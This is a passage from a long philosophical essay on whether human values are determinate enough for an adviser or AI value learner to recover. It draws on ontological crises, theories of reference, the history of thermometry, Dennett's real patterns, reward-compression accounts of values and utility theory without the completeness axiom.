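If she would value helping the sister at 4 in either case, her doubts pose no special problem. The masses have an expected utility of 10p, so she should switch to helping the sister once p falls below 40%. Demski (2021) makes this point in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* about people who believe in their ancestors' ghosts. Losing the belief is manageable if their values already cover a world without ghosts.

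But suppose the widow has always thought that people matter because they have souls. Her utility function then doesn't cover helping the sister in a world without souls, and she has to decide what value to give it.

She could drop the value and enter 0. Arbital describes someone who treasures warmth, learns that heat is only moving particles, and concludes that the universe contains nothing worth treasuring. This is consistent, but it has the odd result that the widow should keep paying for masses even if she is 99% sure that her husband has no soul. A world without souls would be worth 0 whatever she did, so helping the sister would have an expected utility of 4p, compared with 10p for the masses.

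She could instead move the value to the nearest real thing, perhaps a person's memories and character. The sister has both, so helping her could still be worth 4. The husband's memories survive only in his letters and in what other people remember, so she might spend the money preserving the letters. But what counts as nearest depends on which feature of a soul she cared about. If she cared that souls last forever, the atoms of his body might be nearer than his memories.

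When a person values something that doesn't exist, the closest real thing can also be the wrong substitute. Scientists once thought that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. Arbital gives the example of someone who believed this and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. The closest real thing to caloric might be electricity, but she would do better to return to her original feeling about warmth and attach it to whatever makes things warm.

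The widow could similarly ask what the masses were for. If she paid for them because she wanted to keep looking after her husband, she might now look after the sister he used to worry about, and value that at more than 4. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches, but it doesn't guarantee one answer, because she may also have hoped to meet him again, which nothing can now satisfy, or have wanted to do what her church asked.

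She could also discard too much. According to Arbital, the belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who gave up every conclusion she had reached through a belief in souls might also give up her belief in human equality.

Arbital generally favours keeping a value and finding what it applies to in the new picture of the world, but doesn't claim that consistency requires this. Someone who had fully adopted any of these approaches would not want to switch, even on reflection. Arbital appeals instead to what seems sensible to a person who is still confused, and concedes that the argument "could be termed circular". The widow's values before she had doubts may therefore not settle which approach is right for her.

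### Translating a utility function by calculation

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its world-model contains. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes such a crisis as what an agent goes through when its ontology changes, and gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) tries to resolve these crises by calculation. In one of its examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the agent defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal is no longer defined.

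De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each match. If P(t | s) is the probability that matches new state s to old state t, the new utility function is

U_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_old(t)

where the sum runs over all the old states. A new state that matched one old state worth 10 and another worth 0, with equal probabilities, would be worth 5.

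To find these probabilities, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model back to the new one. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that result back. De Blanc looks for the pair of maps that makes these indirect predictions as accurate as possible in both directions, both for what the agent will see and for which state it will be in.

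He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. He ran a computer search from ten random starting points, and the best map it found matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square matched the old second square with a probability of 0.503 and the old third with 0.496. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

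That result depends partly on the choice of goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the middle square a utility of about 0.5, even though the original goal didn't make standing there half as good.

Even the sensible answer involves a guess. The right end was three steps from the left end in the old corridor, but it is four steps away in the new one. The old utility function gave a 1 to a single state, without recording whether that state mattered for being at the right end or for being three steps from the left. De Blanc's method favours the right end because the agent can see when it gets there. But if the programmer had wanted the agent to stand under a lamp three steps from the left end, it would now be one square too far along. The widow's old values are similarly ambiguous if they never distinguished caring about her husband's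 soul from caring about his memories.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that it would take too much computation for large models. Measuring the errors differently, or giving more weight to errors about what the agent sees, might produce a different map. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. And because the method looks for the smallest error, it can return a map even when every available map is bad, so the widow couldn't use it to decide when to give up on finding a replacement for souls.

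Some concepts are guaranteed to translate from one model of the world to another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, if two agents make the same predictions using different latent variables, one agent's variables must be a function of the other's.

For example, suppose two people model the same two very long runs of tosses of a bent coin. One uses the coin's bias, which she can work out from either run alone. The other uses a different variable that accounts for everything the runs have in common, so once he knows it, seeing one run doesn't help him predict the other. His variable must then determine the bias, because otherwise he could learn the bias from the first run and use it to predict the second.

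This is good evidence that people and machines can share many concepts, and the theorems hold approximately when their conditions are nearly met. But the theorems assume that the two agents already make the same predictions, so they don't cover someone whose picture of the world leads her to expect the wrong things. They also don't help with souls if no observation could show whether someone has one.

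### Who decides what counts as a good translation?

Demski thinks translation is almost the right approach. If there is no good translation, he would like a system to recognise this rather than use the least bad one. He also doubts that the person herself has a strong reason to want a translation.

His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose someone wants to be rid of her depression, and an AI system understands all the links between symptoms but has no concept of depression itself. The system shouldn't just convince her that she is cured, and its treatment would work poorly if it relied on her cruder picture of a single condition.

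Demski points out that a person might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can herself. So a system should use models she would trust to track what she cares about. It shouldn't aim to agree with her own estimates, because it could do that by fooling her. On this view, her beliefs and preferences help determine which model of depression counts as better, and therefore how to translate her wish to be rid of depression into that model.

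This avoids imposing someone else's translation on her, but it brings circularity back. The widow may trust her priest more than a neuroscientist about souls, and the priest may tell her to keep paying for masses. Her trust in him rests on the picture of the world that she now doubts. We could translate that trust into the new picture before relying on it, but we would need a translation rule, and choosing one would again depend on her preferences.

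As with the nurse's two experiences, the result could depend on whether the widow talked to the priest or the neuroscientist last. Demski recognises that people may not trust their own first reactions. Someone who has built her whole morality on a belief in her ancestors' ghosts might keep her values and drop the explanation, keep only simple pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which values she would have reached without the belief. He thinks she would need philosophical help to choose.

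In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski suggests a way to avoid some of the translation. He prefers a theory, based on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent values events described in its own terms. Tables and quarks have equal standing, so the agent can value a table without first defining it by its quarks. Many people instead assume that a utility function scores complete physical states of the universe, so it has to change whenever physics does. The main requirement of the Jeffrey-Bolker theory is consistency, meaning that an event's value is the average of the values of the more specific ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities.

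Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of the essay, agrees that the problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language for describing events or how the values of those events should change as the agent learns. The widow can value "his soul is at peace" without describing it in terms of particles, which is an improvement. But she still has to decide how much "his sister is comfortable, and there are no souls" is worth, and consistency alone doesn't determine that.

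### Do ordinary concepts need rescuing?

Most people can learn that their picture of the world was wrong without a crisis. They went on enjoying sunsets after learning that the Earth moves, and they don't throw away their socks on learning that socks are only threads. Arbital's default is that we should go on valuing something as before if it turns out to consist of something else.

A reader of Demski's post objected that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect her family. The same could apply to losing faith in God. A former believer has lost something very important from her picture of the world, but it still contains her children, her neighbours and her work.

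The objection is right about most of what people value. The nurse's choice between managing a ward and caring for patients doesn't depend on what patients are made of, so her difficulty has another source. Concepts survive a change of theory easily when the new theory contains something with the same effects. Moving particles melt ice just as heat did, and the threads in a sock keep feet warm. But when the new theory divides those effects between two things, as with the heat of chilli peppers and of fireplaces, or contains nothing that produces them, people have to decide how to apply the concept, and they may decide differently.

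An ordinary concept can also fail to apply clearly when circumstances change. Suppose someone could make a perfect copy of the husband's memories and character. People have always talked about survival in a world without such copies, so the widow could know exactly what the copy was and still not know whether she had him back.

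## Can an approximation refer to values nobody has observed?

People talk about "what I really want" much as the widow talks about souls. They are confident that it exists, although nobody has observed it and they disagree about what it is like. They may still be referring to something real. A villager in 1750 had never heard of molecules, yet she could talk about water and be right or wrong about where to dig for it. Philosophers of language have tried to explain how a word can refer to something its users describe badly, and why some words refer to nothing.

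### Naming something you can't describe

An older theory held that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind. In lectures from 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke gave a counterexample. All that many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. The older theory implies that when these people say "Gödel", they are talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they were plainly talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. On Kripke's view, the name refers to Gödel because his parents gave it to him and each later speaker picked it up from an earlier one, intending to use it for the same man.

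Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about substances in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). The villager uses "water" for the liquid in rivers and rain, and for anything else of the same underlying kind, though she can't say what that kind is. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. If the villager went there and called that liquid water, she would be wrong, even though no chemist of her time could have corrected her.

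If "what I really want" works like "water", the nurse can refer to her values by pointing to clear cases, such as wanting a frightened patient to feel safe. Her values would be whatever underlying thing those cases have in common, and she could be badly wrong about what else belongs with them. But the cases might have nothing in common, in which case the phrase wouldn't refer to any single thing.

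The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier correctly predicted where to find Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he proposed that another unseen planet caused an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called this planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Einstein's general theory of relativity then accounted for Mercury's orbit without another planet, so "Vulcan" had never referred to anything.

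Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, when in fact they take up oxygen. This case is harder for a purely causal theory of reference, because something did cause the talk of phlogiston. If the word had meant "whatever is responsible for burning", it would have referred to oxygen, and the chemists would only have been wrong about which way it moved.

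David Lewis's view handles this better, because it lets descriptions help determine what a term refers to. A theoretical term refers to whatever comes close enough to doing what the theory describes. If several things fit about equally well, the term refers to the most natural one, meaning the one that marks a real similarity rather than an arbitrary grouping. Atoms were close enough to the indivisible particles of earlier theories that physicists kept the word after splitting one, but oxygen wasn't close enough to what phlogiston was supposed to be for "phlogiston" to refer to it. How close is close enough depends partly on the people using the word.

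A word can also turn out to cover two things. Jewellers call two different minerals jade, and Putnam used this to show that samples need not share one hidden nature. So there are at least three ways an investigation of values could end:

| Word | What investigators found | A parallel finding about "what I really want" |
|---|---|---|
| Water | One substance in nearly all the samples | One thing in a person that explains her choices, feelings and statements |
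| Jade | Two minerals | Two things that usually go together but can come apart |
| Phlogiston | Nothing close enough to the description | Many separate influences, none of which does what people expect of values |

Richard Boyd extended the causal approach to moral terms in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He proposed that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These things tend to support one another, and over time their effects on people regulate how people use the word. "Healthy" seems to work like this too, since it covers many bodily conditions that help sustain each other.

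Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by imagining another planet. Its people use "good" to praise and recommend things, as we do, but a different cluster regulates their use of the word. Boyd's theory implies that they are talking about something else, but most readers feel that these people disagree with us about what is good. This matters less for "what I really want", because two people can want different things without disagreeing, but it does apply to one person at two ages. If one cluster of concerns regulated the nurse's talk of what she wanted at 25 and another regulates it at 33, Boyd's theory implies that when she says she never really wanted to be a manager, she isn't contradicting anything she said before, even though she means to.

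"What I really want" has one advantage over "Vulcan": people do choose, enjoy and regret things, so there are plenty of samples to investigate. It is still uncertain whether one thing underlies them all.

### Checking thermometers without knowing the temperature

Scientists studying heat faced a similar question. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) asks how they tested thermometers before they had any they could trust. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain that a thermometer shows only the height of a liquid, so we need a law to convert that height into temperature, but we need to know the temperature to test the law. Anyone inferring values from behaviour needs a similar law, because they have to assume something about the planner.

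Thermometers with different liquids also gave different readings. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all be set to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the resulting temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, and his own theory of heat implied that it was false.

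In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that relied on almost no theory. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, two thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

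Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to correct for a small amount of air in the connecting tubes. According to NYU's notes, this was legitimate because the correction was small and he judged the apparatus by whether its final readings agreed. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct the starting point.

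*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay about Chang's book, explains that when very different instruments agree, one cause probably lies behind all their readings, and that cause deserves the name "temperature". This is close to Lewis's view of reference. The essay also warns that agreement is only evidence of a single cause, since two distinct properties can rise and fall together over the range people have checked.

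So the circularity in self-knowledge need not prevent the nurse from learning what she values. She can check what she says against what she chooses, and both against how she feels at the end of a shift, without trusting any of them completely. If they increasingly supported the same ranking of jobs, she would have good reason to think she had discovered something about her values.

The comparison has several limits, though. Regnault assumed that air in one place has one temperature at a time, so he could treat disagreement as a fault in the instruments. The dispute about values is over whether a person has a single value for each outcome. The reversals between choosing and pricing bets may come from a faulty method, or there may have been no single value to measure. Regnault's test wouldn't help if choosing and pricing each gave consistent answers but disagreed with each other. He met a mild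 version of this problem when a thermometer containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320°C.

Agreement also counts for less if the instruments influence each other. Two thermometers wired to copy each other would pass Regnault's test at any temperature. Similarly, several of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed an answer only after an interviewer pointed out that it conflicted with another.

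Measuring a temperature or a value can change it. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea, but a physicist can calculate by how much, or use a smaller thermometer. Asking the nurse why she wants to be a manager may strengthen the wish, and nobody knows how to subtract that effect. Physicists also later developed a theory of heat, which William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, but there is nothing comparable for values yet.

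### When is a pattern real?

Perhaps values can be real without being a hidden quantity like temperature. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends an intermediate position about beliefs and desires, comparing them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't a part of an object, but engineers need it to predict when things will topple. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it has no use.

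Dennett uses compression to explain what makes a pattern real. Suppose a picture is made of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture is random, there is no shorter way to send it. But if it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

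The saving depends on the amount of noise. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. The list takes about 730 bits if a quarter of the dots are wrong, and all 900 if half are wrong, because no pattern remains.

Beliefs and desires summarize human behaviour very compactly. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck from the fact that he sees it coming and doesn't want to get hurt. In principle, you could also predict this by tracing light into his eyes and signals through his nerves, but nobody could do the calculation.

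Dennett doesn't infer from this that the brain must contain a neat list of desires. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that it must, with noise added on the way to behaviour, as someone might print perfect bars and then scatter stray dots over them. Dennett shows that sharp bars can also come from blurred ones. He took a picture of blurred bands and repeatedly made small patches all black or all white, according to the majority of their dots, until sharp edges appeared that weren't in the original. He and Paul Churchland suspect that language does something similar, because words are distinct from one another even when the states they describe are not. When the nurse says she wants patients and not paperwork, her sentence may be more definite than the states that produced it.

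### Values as a pattern in rewards

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, apply the compression test to values. Their data are the brain's reward signals, the internal responses that make an experience feel good or bad and shape later behaviour. They think the brain uses these signals as evidence about what the person values. On this view, a person's values are real to the extent that her reward signals can be described compactly as the output of one consistent valuation of things in the world.

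The title refers to a sense in which fictional things can be real. Suppose a television shows a computer-generated object. It doesn't exist outside the television, but a viewer can recognise it from one scene to the next, find a scratch on it, and predict that the scratch will still be there later. Readers can also be wrong about Harry Potter. Wentworth and Lorell think reward signals are like the television, in that people see their values only through these signals and there is no further object behind them.

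Fiction also has gaps, which they don't discuss. The Harry Potter books settle that Harry has a scar, but nothing settles how many hairs he has on his head. If values are like that, a person can make real discoveries about her values and still face questions about them that have no answer.

The account also distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. Say that listing all of a woman's reward signals one by one takes 200 bits. (A real record would need vastly more, and these figures are invented.) The alternatives are to describe one valuation, or to describe two and the date when one replaced the other, and then to list whatever signals this leaves unexplained:

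| Description | Bits for the valuations | Bits for what they leave out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valuation | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| One valuation | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Two valuations | 55 | 55 | 110 |

Using one valuation saves 80 bits, so there is something for her to be right or wrong about. Adding a second saves another 10, so the best description is that her values changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of what can change a person's values. If the total with two valuations had been 130 bits, we should say that her values stayed the same and she learned more about them. Their example of such learning is someone who believes he values power, then finds that he is squeamish about stepping on other people to get it, and realises that he would have been squeamish all along.

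A description's length depends on the language it uses, so a different language could reverse the preference for two valuations over one. If a language needed 15 more bits to describe a switch between valuations, two valuations would take 125 bits and one would give a shorter description. Including some valuation would still be justified unless the language added 80 bits. Wentworth (2025) acknowledges in *What Is the Alignment Problem?* that several descriptions are usually almost as short as the shortest, and that people with different starting assumptions will rank them differently. He therefore doesn't think that choosing the single shortest one is a convincing answer to underdetermination.

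More data can strengthen the case for two valuations. If the record were twice as long and equally noisy, one valuation would take 30 + 180 = 210 bits and two would take 55 + 110 = 165, so the advantage of using two would grow from 10 bits to 45. With half as much data, one valuation would take 75 bits and two would take 82.5, so the shorter description would no longer include a change. This dependence on the amount of data is harmless if the woman's values are already a fact and compression is only a way of finding out about them. But if compression makes them a fact, then whether her values changed at 33 could depend on how long she lives, which is stranger.

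### Rats, salt and drugs

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay objected that it confuses values with rewards, and used rats as an example. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the experiment. Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty tastes. When they are short of salt, they start to want it, even before tasting it in that state and finding that they now like it. The reader thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had always valued keeping their bodies in balance than to conclude, from a simple reading of their rewards, that their values had reversed.

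The reply was that compression can favour this description too. If a single valuation that includes bodily balance gives the shortest account of the rats' rewards, then their values didn't change. This seems right about the rats, but it makes the number of valuations depend on what a valuation can include. "Values salt when short of it" sounds like one stable value, while "values management until 33 and patients afterwards" sounds like two values joined together, even though it also fits into one sentence. The two-valuation description in the table could count as one valuation that includes a date, and it would still take 110 bits. So some criterion besides length has to allow a valuation to depend on a shortage of salt but not on a date.

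Wentworth and Lorell think that people treat the rush from a drug as interference with the reward signal, just as a viewer would blame the television set if half of the picture suddenly turned blue. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, replied that some people say they love the drug and think it's awesome. On his account, a person says she wants the drug if she likes the idea of herself pursuing it, and describes the urge as an intrusion if that idea repels her, perhaps because of what other people would think. She disowns the urge because of how she feels about pursuing the drug, not because she has detected a fault in the signal.

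Byrnes also describes someone whose allergy pill makes him steadily more tired. At first he sees the tiredness as something the pill is doing to him, and he fights it. Eventually he gives up on his work and his resolutions and just wants to sleep. The pill affects him the same way before and after he gives up.

The paper's answer is that its account can include this, because the drug and the thought of pursuing it may produce different rewards, and the brain can value each separately. That explains how both feelings could appear in a description of someone's values, but not which one is the fault. Her rewards could be described by saying that she values the drug highly, or that the drug adds a false signal whenever she takes it. Both descriptions must include the same link between the drug and the reward, so they should be about equally long. Pharmacology supports the second description to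 some extent, but coffee, exercise and antidepressants also act on the brain, and people don't dismiss all their effects as interference.

Another reader imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device that could program new ones. This reader would still have reasons to restore some rewards and not others, so values seemed to control the signals, not the reverse. The authors compared this to restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy, which is useful in an emergency even though the database is normally the authoritative record. That is a fair account of where values come from, but if a person's remembered values can outlast her rewards and correct them, the data we should compress presumably also include those memories.

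### Two patterns in the same person

Dennett already knew that compression might not give a single answer. He imagines two men, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each interpretation predicts most of what she does, and both men treat the rest as noise. Their predictions sometimes conflict, even about whether she will kill herself, and each man is sometimes right. If neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would improve his interpretation, Dennett holds that the two interpretations describe equally real patterns in her behavior, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the correct description of her beliefs and desires.

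Even if Brown correctly predicts the suicide, that needn't settle his dispute with Jones. Jones can count his own failure to predict it as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett adds that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong, and that needing an elaborate story to explain away each failure is a good sign that it is.

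The same thing could happen with rewards. In one valuation the nurse might care most about her patients, and in another about being needed, with each giving a total of 120 bits. The two would match on nearly everything in her past but differ on whether she should take a job training new nurses. The compression test would then show that she has values, in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, but not which valuation is hers.

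One possible way out is to average the two sets of predictions, which would usually be more accurate than using either alone. Over a long enough record, the added accuracy would shorten the total description by more than including both valuations would lengthen it. But the shortest description would then contain two valuations operating at the same time, which is further from a single utility function than where we started.

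Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test for real patterns, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. A pattern counts as well established if a short program can do the interpreting. This would exclude interpretations that need a special excuse for each piece of behaviour, but it wouldn't exclude Brown's or Jones's if both were simple.

### Why should the simplest description win?

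Scientists prefer simple theories because they expect them to be better guides to the truth. Carlsmith asks what justifies that preference in ethics if there is no ethical truth to find. Philosophers often fit a simple theory to people's intuitions about particular cases, then reject the intuitions that fit it too poorly. Someone who doesn't believe in an independent moral truth could refuse to do this and do whatever seems best in each case. Her policy would be complicated, but Carlsmith doesn't see why she should care, since deciding what to do isn't the same as predicting what she will do.

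Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. Reward signals are real events in a brain, so a description of them can be right or wrong, and a simple valuation may predict future rewards better than a long list of past ones. That justifies using simplicity as a guide to rewards, but not treating whatever the simple description leaves out as a mistake about what the person wants.

Suppose a woman enjoys beautiful and useful things, and also loves an ugly vase that belonged to her mother. The shortest description of her rewards might leave the vase among the exceptions, because a special clause for it would add more bits than it saved. That is sensible for prediction, but she may care about the vase more than anything else in the house, and the extra length of the description is no reason for her to throw it away.

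Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stop looking for principles, because someone who never looks for them has no way to notice that her immediate reactions are cruel or prejudiced. He mentions slaveholders, who could have defended themselves by appealing to what seemed intuitive. But a slaveholder's rewards might have had a very compact description, so compressing them would not have corrected him.

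### Feelings as the brain's record of value

More directly, "what I really want" could refer to something in the brain that functions as a person's values. Sotala suggests affect, the positive or negative feeling that a thought or experience carries. He starts from reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which an agent gets now, and value, the reward it can expect from a situation later. Brains need some way to store value. He proposes that people form concepts that group situations in which they have been rewarded, and that the feeling attached to each concept records its value. On his account, people eventually value those concepts and situations for their own sake.

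Several findings fit this account. People's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after controlling for their general outlook. Fear also spreads from a bad outcome to whatever leads to it, as a low value would in a learning system. Someone afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then people who might invite him to one.

Sotala prefers this to defining values by choices, partly because choices can misrepresent what people want. In one test, small children pointed at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five even though they understood the rule, but few people would infer that they preferred two treats.

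If Sotala is right, "what I really want" could resemble "water", with affect as the hidden nature that the clear cases share. But it could equally resemble "jade". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and that researchers can suppress one without suppressing the other. Sotala chooses liking, because a want that brings no liking seems to him more like a compulsion than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. The nurse may dread every night she spends with a dying patient and still think that nothing she does matters more. That makes liking an awkward choice, unless what she likes is the idea of the work rather than the work itself.

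*Computational anatomy of human values (2023)* offers another candidate. It argues that values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and that the brain then links to good or bad feelings and to behaviour. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

Affect also wouldn't provide a utility function by itself. In Sotala's account, it has to vary with context, so that food has a different value for someone who is hungry, and he sees no theoretical reason why a person's feelings should give a consistent ranking. He suspects that people resolve conflicts by thinking about each side until one feels right, and that the order in which they consider their dilemmas could change the result. So even if affect is a real part of the brain, it could still not determine which job the nurse really wants.

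### What would count against it

Wentworth and Lorell accept that their claim is empirical and that a sceptic would be entirely right if rewards didn't compress in the way they describe. Wentworth compares this to a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order. The wish makes sense because hens form something close to a line, with each hen pecking those below her, and a few exceptions don't matter. But if hens mostly pecked one another in circles, there would be no third place, and the farmer would have to rearrange the flock or ask himself why he had cared about third place.

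Finding a description shorter than the raw list of reward signals would be weak evidence for values, because almost any regularity in the signals makes a shorter description possible. Rewards that depended only on sleep, novelty and the time since the last meal would compress very well even if the person valued nothing in particular. The claim to test is that a description built from lasting valuations of things in the world is shorter than other kinds of description and still predicts rewards in situations it wasn't fitted to.

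Several results would refute it, or at least the idea that each person has one valuation at a time. Researchers might find that moods and surroundings predict someone's rewards as well as any valuation does. They might find that the best description needs a separate valuation for each setting, such as the ward, home and the pub, and that the number of valuations keeps growing as they collect more data. Or they might find many valuations of nearly equal length that disagree about the choices she cares about most.

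Nobody is close to running this test on a whole person. Wentworth says there is little rigorous research on these patterns, and Sotala acknowledges that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. Researchers would also have to decide which brain signals count as rewards, and Wentworth denies that a person's values are simply her dopamine levels.

Each reward signal is a response to one experience, so a person's signals could fit a single valuation perfectly even if she chose Paris over Rome, Rome over Madrid, and Madrid over Paris. Her choices and her reward signals would then disagree, even though each stayed the same when measured again.

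## What should a learner do if values are only partly determinate?

Anyone who has to advise a person, or build a machine to do it, can't wait until researchers know whether that person's choices and reward signals fit a single valuation. Some of the person's preferences will be clear, and an adviser can act on those. For the rest, the adviser has to decide whether there are answers still to be found.

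Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had nobody else. Suppose two utility functions, u and v, both fit everything he firmly prefers, and nothing else about him favours one over the other:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Join the Free French | 8 | 3 |
| Stay with his mother | 4 | 7 |
| Sit out the war alone abroad | 3 | 2 |

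Sitting out the war scores lowest on both u and v, so an adviser can rule it out. But joining scores higher than staying on u and lower on v, so his values don't determine which of the two he should choose.

### Several utility functions at once

Robert Aumann thought completeness was the most questionable of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and he developed a theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). In his approach, whenever a person prefers one lottery to another, a single utility function gives the lottery she prefers the higher expected utility. But the function also ranks lotteries that she has never been able to compare. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which is false in general but true when a finite number of functions define the preferences, as in the student's case.

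Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested another approach in passing, a utility with several dimensions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) worked out a version of it in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They proved that if someone's preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

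Here p and q are lotteries, and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. If every function in the set ranks p above q, she prefers p. If some rank p higher and others rank q higher, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. We can multiply u or v by a positive number, or add a sum of them with positive weights to the set, without changing what the student prefers, because an option that scores higher on both also scores higher on the sum. Dubra and colleagues showed that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when adding all such multiples and sums, along with constants and limits, expands them into the same larger set.

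We can't find his real preference by averaging u and v, because they have no common scale, just as the nurse's informed selves had none. Joining and staying both average 5.5, but if we double every number in v, the averages become 7 for joining and 9 for staying.

The average is one of Aumann's single functions. Manolo (2002), a pseudonymous draft with the same title as the paper by Dubra and colleagues, points out that nobody could recover the original preferences from such a function. An adviser can use the average to find an acceptable option, but not to tell which other options were also acceptable.

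Engineers use weighted sums anyway, often for good practical reasons. The planning software in a self-driving car scores each possible path by adding up terms such as safety, comfort and progress, and engineers tune the weights in test scenarios so that the car drives acceptably. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement. It would be a mistake to infer from them how much passengers value comfort compared with a pedestrian's safety.

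### Hard choices and commitment

Philosophers use a small-improvement test to distinguish options that are equally good from options that someone can't rank. Suppose the Free French offer the student a slightly more useful posting, which scores 8.5 on u and 3.5 on v, higher than the original posting on both. If joining and staying had been equally good, the new posting would be better than staying. But it still scores lower than staying on v, so he remains torn. An adviser that averaged the two functions would tell him to go, because the new posting averages 6 and staying averages 5.5.

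Wang argues that AI systems designed as optimisers can't identify when a choice is hard in this way. A system that uses a weighted sum always ranks the options. The main alternative is to keep every Pareto-optimal option, meaning every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. But this groups hard choices with easy ones. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if one objective is saving lives and the other is enjoying cake.

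A set of utility functions can avoid this problem, because each function already combines everything a person cares about. Every function that fits a decent person's firm preferences would put preventing the Holocaust first. The functions differ only where the person's trade-offs are unsettled. A learner still has to find out which functions belong in the set, which is harder than listing objectives.

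The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that someone in the student's position can do more than pick arbitrarily. She describes such options as "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither better nor equal. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that when the reasons a person already has don't settle a choice, he can create new ones by committing himself. If the student commits himself to his mother, her needs give him a stronger reason to stay than they did before.

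In terms of the table, committing removes u from the set and leaves v as his only utility function. An adviser who sees him stay contentedly for years might wrongly conclude that v had been his true utility function all along.

One objection is that if people can create reasons by an act of will, the student could also create a reason to sit out the war. Chang answers that commitments count only among options that the student's existing reasons leave on a par, and those reasons have already ruled out sitting out the war. It is less clear how a commitment differs from picking an option and growing used to it. Perhaps the difference is that someone who has committed himself will treat giving up as a failure, but that is a later attitude, which he might also acquire by habit.

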